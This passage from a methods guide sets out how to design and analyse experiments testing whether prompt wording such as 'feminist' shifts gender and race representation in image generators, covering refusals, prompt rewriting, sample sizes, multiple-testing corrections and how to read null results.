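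If software does the labelling, people should check a random sample of its labels for each version of the prompt, because the software's error rate can change with the figures' expressions. Researchers should also set the rule for excluding an unreliable human rater in advance. *IMPLICIT-Bench* dropped one of 13 raters because that rater's average correlation with the others was below a preset limit of 0.40.

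### Refusals, group pictures and rewritten prompts

Some requests will produce no picture, so the researcher should allow the same number of retries for every version of the prompt and report how often each version failed. Retrying may not help much, since Nano Banana 2 failed on all three attempts for 245 of the 1,831 neutral prompts in *IMPLICIT-Bench*.

The benchmark's guidelines also warn against filling in missing results. It is safer to report the range of results that the missing pictures could have produced. Suppose 400 feminist prompts produce 360 pictures and 40 refusals, and 126 of the pictures (35%) show women. If the 40 refused prompts had all produced pictures of men, the share of women would be 31.5%. If they had all produced pictures of women, it would be 41.5%. A conclusion that holds for both figures doesn't depend on what the refused prompts would have produced.

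Replacing unusable pictures creates a similar problem. Weinmann and colleagues replaced 59 Midjourney portraits because their faces were hidden or partly covered, but none from the other two systems. They reported those numbers, and anyone else who replaces pictures should too, because a wording that often produces unusable pictures is worse for users.

Group pictures should stay in the results. Each picture can count once, using the share of women among the people whose gender the labellers can judge, so that a crowd of ten women doesn't count as much as ten portraits. Counting every picture that includes at least one woman would be misleading. If each person has a 20% chance of being a woman, about 49% of pictures with three people will include at least one, compared with 20% of portraits, even though the balance of men and women is the same.

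Hidden rewriting makes it hard to tell whether the language model or the image model responded to the wording. The sample response in OpenAI's technical reference has a field called "revised_prompt", which the researcher should save whenever it contains text. The product may have rewritten the prompt even if the field is empty.

If a product lets users switch off prompt rewriting, it's worth testing with rewriting both on and off. Testing with it on shows what ordinary users get, while testing with it off comes closer to measuring the word's effect on the image model. Open generators can also have a default system prompt, and *Aligned but Stereotypical?* found that it can strengthen stereotypes. The researcher should use the same system prompt for every version of the wording and publish it.

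### How many pictures the test needs

Suppose the neutral prompts produce 20% women and the researcher wants to be able to detect a rise to 35%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The number of independent pictures per version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

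With *p*₁ = 0.20 and *p*₂ = 0.35, this gives about 136. Halving the rise to 7.5 points would roughly quadruple the number.

But the pictures aren't independent, because 20 pictures of plumbers tend to resemble one another more than pictures of different jobs do. The design effect shows how many times more pictures this requires:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of pictures per occupation and *ρ* is the correlation between pictures of the same occupation. With 20 pictures and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The test then needs about 394 pictures per version, which rounds up to 400 so that each occupation has 20. On real language-model tests with related questions, Miller found that the correct margin of error could be three times the one calculated by ignoring the correlation.

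Using the same occupations in every version can lower the number. A job that the generator strongly associates with men lowers the share of women in both the neutral and the feminist sets, so much of its influence disappears when the researcher subtracts one share from the other. The saving depends on *r*, the correlation between the jobs' underlying shares of women under the two wordings:

paired design effect = (1 − *ρ*) + *m* × *ρ* × (1 − *r*)

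These are the numbers needed with 20 occupations and *ρ* = 0.1:

| Correlation between wordings (*r*) | Pictures per occupation | Pictures per version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 160 |
| 1 | 7 | 140 |

It would be unwise to cut the sample this much before the test, because *r* is unknown and *ρ* may be higher than 0.1. In Gupta and Brown's study, the gap between historically male and historically female jobs alone implies a *ρ* of about 0.2. At that value, a test that used different jobs for each wording would need at least 28 jobs per wording, however many pictures it made of each. With the same 20 jobs for both wordings and an *r* of 0.5, 17 pictures per job would be enough. Matching the seeds may reduce the noise further, but the plan shouldn't rely on it.

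All of this assumes the researcher wants to draw conclusions about occupations in general. If the claim is only about these 20 jobs, the choice of jobs adds no uncertainty, but few readers will care only about these 20. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can estimate sample sizes by simulation when items are correlated, and the same approach would work here.

### A warning from the prompt-sensitivity index

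Small samples can make a generator look sensitive to wording when it isn't. Gupta and Brown calculated a prompt-sensitivity index by taking the standard deviation of the share of men across five phrasings for each job, then averaging over the jobs. The index rose from 9.6 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and they concluded that newer models are more sensitive to phrasing.

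Each phrasing had only 20 pictures per job, however. Even if all five phrasings had exactly the same effect, the shares would differ by chance. When 77% of the pictures show men, as in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the expected spread is:

√(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 20) = 0.094, or about 9 points

Nearly all of the 9.6 could therefore be noise. The amount depends on the job, because chance produces a spread of about 5 points when 95% of the pictures show men and 11 points when 60% do. The average of those two figures, which are close to the model's results for historically male and historically female jobs, is about 8 points. Chance could also explain why Gupta and Brown found more sensitivity in the historically female jobs, where the pictures were more evenly split between men and women.

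The rise to 13.3 is harder to dismiss as chance, since the same rough calculation for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium also gives about 8 points. Newer models may well be more sensitive to wording, but it's unclear by how much because the study has no noise check. The repeated seeds also make it harder to calculate how much the results would vary by chance.

A simple check is to shuffle the phrasing labels among the pictures of each job, recalculate the index, and repeat this many times. The results show how large the index would be if phrasing made no difference. *IMPLICIT-Bench* uses this kind of check when comparing pictures of the same subject generated from a full-scene prompt and from a plain "a photo of" prompt. The average squared difference in stereotyping was 0.198, and it was still 0.095 after shuffling, so about half of the apparent difference was due to chance.

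The feminist-wording test has only five pictures per phrasing for each job. If women appeared in 20% of pictures overall, their share in a set of five would typically vary by about 18 percentage points by chance. The test can therefore compare phrasings only across all 20 jobs combined.

### Analysing the results

In the main analysis, the researcher calculates the share of women with "feminist" minus the share with its placebo for each occupation. The average of these 20 differences is the estimated effect. To get a margin of error, the researcher can draw 20 occupations at random from the list, allowing repeats, recalculate the average, and do this several thousand times. All the pictures of an occupation must stay together, because treating each phrasing as a separate occupation would make the result look more certain than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift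 in Language Models* resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases for the same reason.

Readers should also see all 20 differences. If "feminist" adds women in construction jobs and men in nursing jobs, the average difference could be zero even though the word has a large effect. Pooling the jobs can also mislead, as it did when Kolli and colleagues got opposite results from pooled and separate jobs.

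The two neutral sets help check whether the new wording affects mostly male and mostly female jobs differently. A job that happened to get few women in one set will probably get more in the next, whatever the wording. Researchers can use the first neutral set to sort the jobs into the two groups and measure the change from the second, so that they don't mistake this shift for an effect of the wording.

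A single statistical model can compare all the versions at once. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) does this for language models that answer the same questions. A similar model for image prompts would test the effect of wording, treat the occupations as a random sample, and should allow the effect to differ between jobs. Weinmann and colleagues had to abandon one regression because Stable Diffusion XL produced no images of women for "a competent person". Simple differences between shares still work in such cases, so they should be kept as a backup.

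Comparing five wordings with the neutral prompt on four outcomes in four generators takes 80 tests, and about four would look significant at the 5% level even if no wording had any effect. A better plan is to name three main tests in advance, all on the share of women. Two compare "feminist" and "intersectional" with the short placebo, and the third compares equality wording with the long placebo.

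Holm's method can then keep the chance of any false alarm among the three tests at 5%. The smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 3, the next below 0.05 ÷ 2 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first failure. The stricter first threshold raises the number of independent pictures needed from 136 to about 181. If the main claim is that at least one of four generators responds, the correction has to cover all 12 tests.

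The other comparisons are exploratory. The Benjamini-Hochberg method suits them because it limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results. *evalci* applies such corrections to every comparison, including any that a researcher might want to leave out of the report.

### Small intersectional groups

Testing the "intersectional" prompts requires counting combinations such as Black women, and these counts will be small. Detecting a rise in Black women from 2% to 6% of pictures takes about 373 independent pictures per version, and more once the similarity between pictures of the same job is taken into account. The experiment could detect such a change only across all 20 occupations combined, and only if that similarity is low.

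Results for one job will be very imprecise. If none of the 20 pictures of plumbers shows a Black woman, the true share could still be as high as 17%. That limit comes from the Clopper-Pearson method, a cautious way to calculate a 95% interval. *How I Met Your Bias* uses the same method for shares of stereotyped pictures. The researcher should therefore choose in advance one or two combinations to draw conclusions about, and publish only the counts for the rest.

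### What a null result would mean

To tell whether a word has no effect or the test failed to detect one, the researcher has to decide in advance what size of change would be too small to matter, such as less than 10 percentage points in either direction. If the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within those limits, that is good evidence that any effect is small.

With 400 pictures per version, about 20% women in both sets and a paired design effect of 1.9, that interval would extend about 6 points on either side of the estimate. An estimated rise of 2 points would give a range from −4 to 8, which rules out a change of 10 points, while an estimated rise of 5 would give −1 to 11, which is inconclusive.

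The results for the other versions also affect how to interpret the result for "feminist". If "a Black woman plumber" didn't produce more women either, we couldn't conclude anything about the word from a null result for "feminist". If "feminist" and "environmentalist" both raised the share of women by 10 points, adding "feminist" would still produce more women, but probably because political words in general have this effect.

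A test that finds no change in the share of women doesn't rule out changes in other outcomes, and its result applies only to the generators, dates and English phrasings tested.
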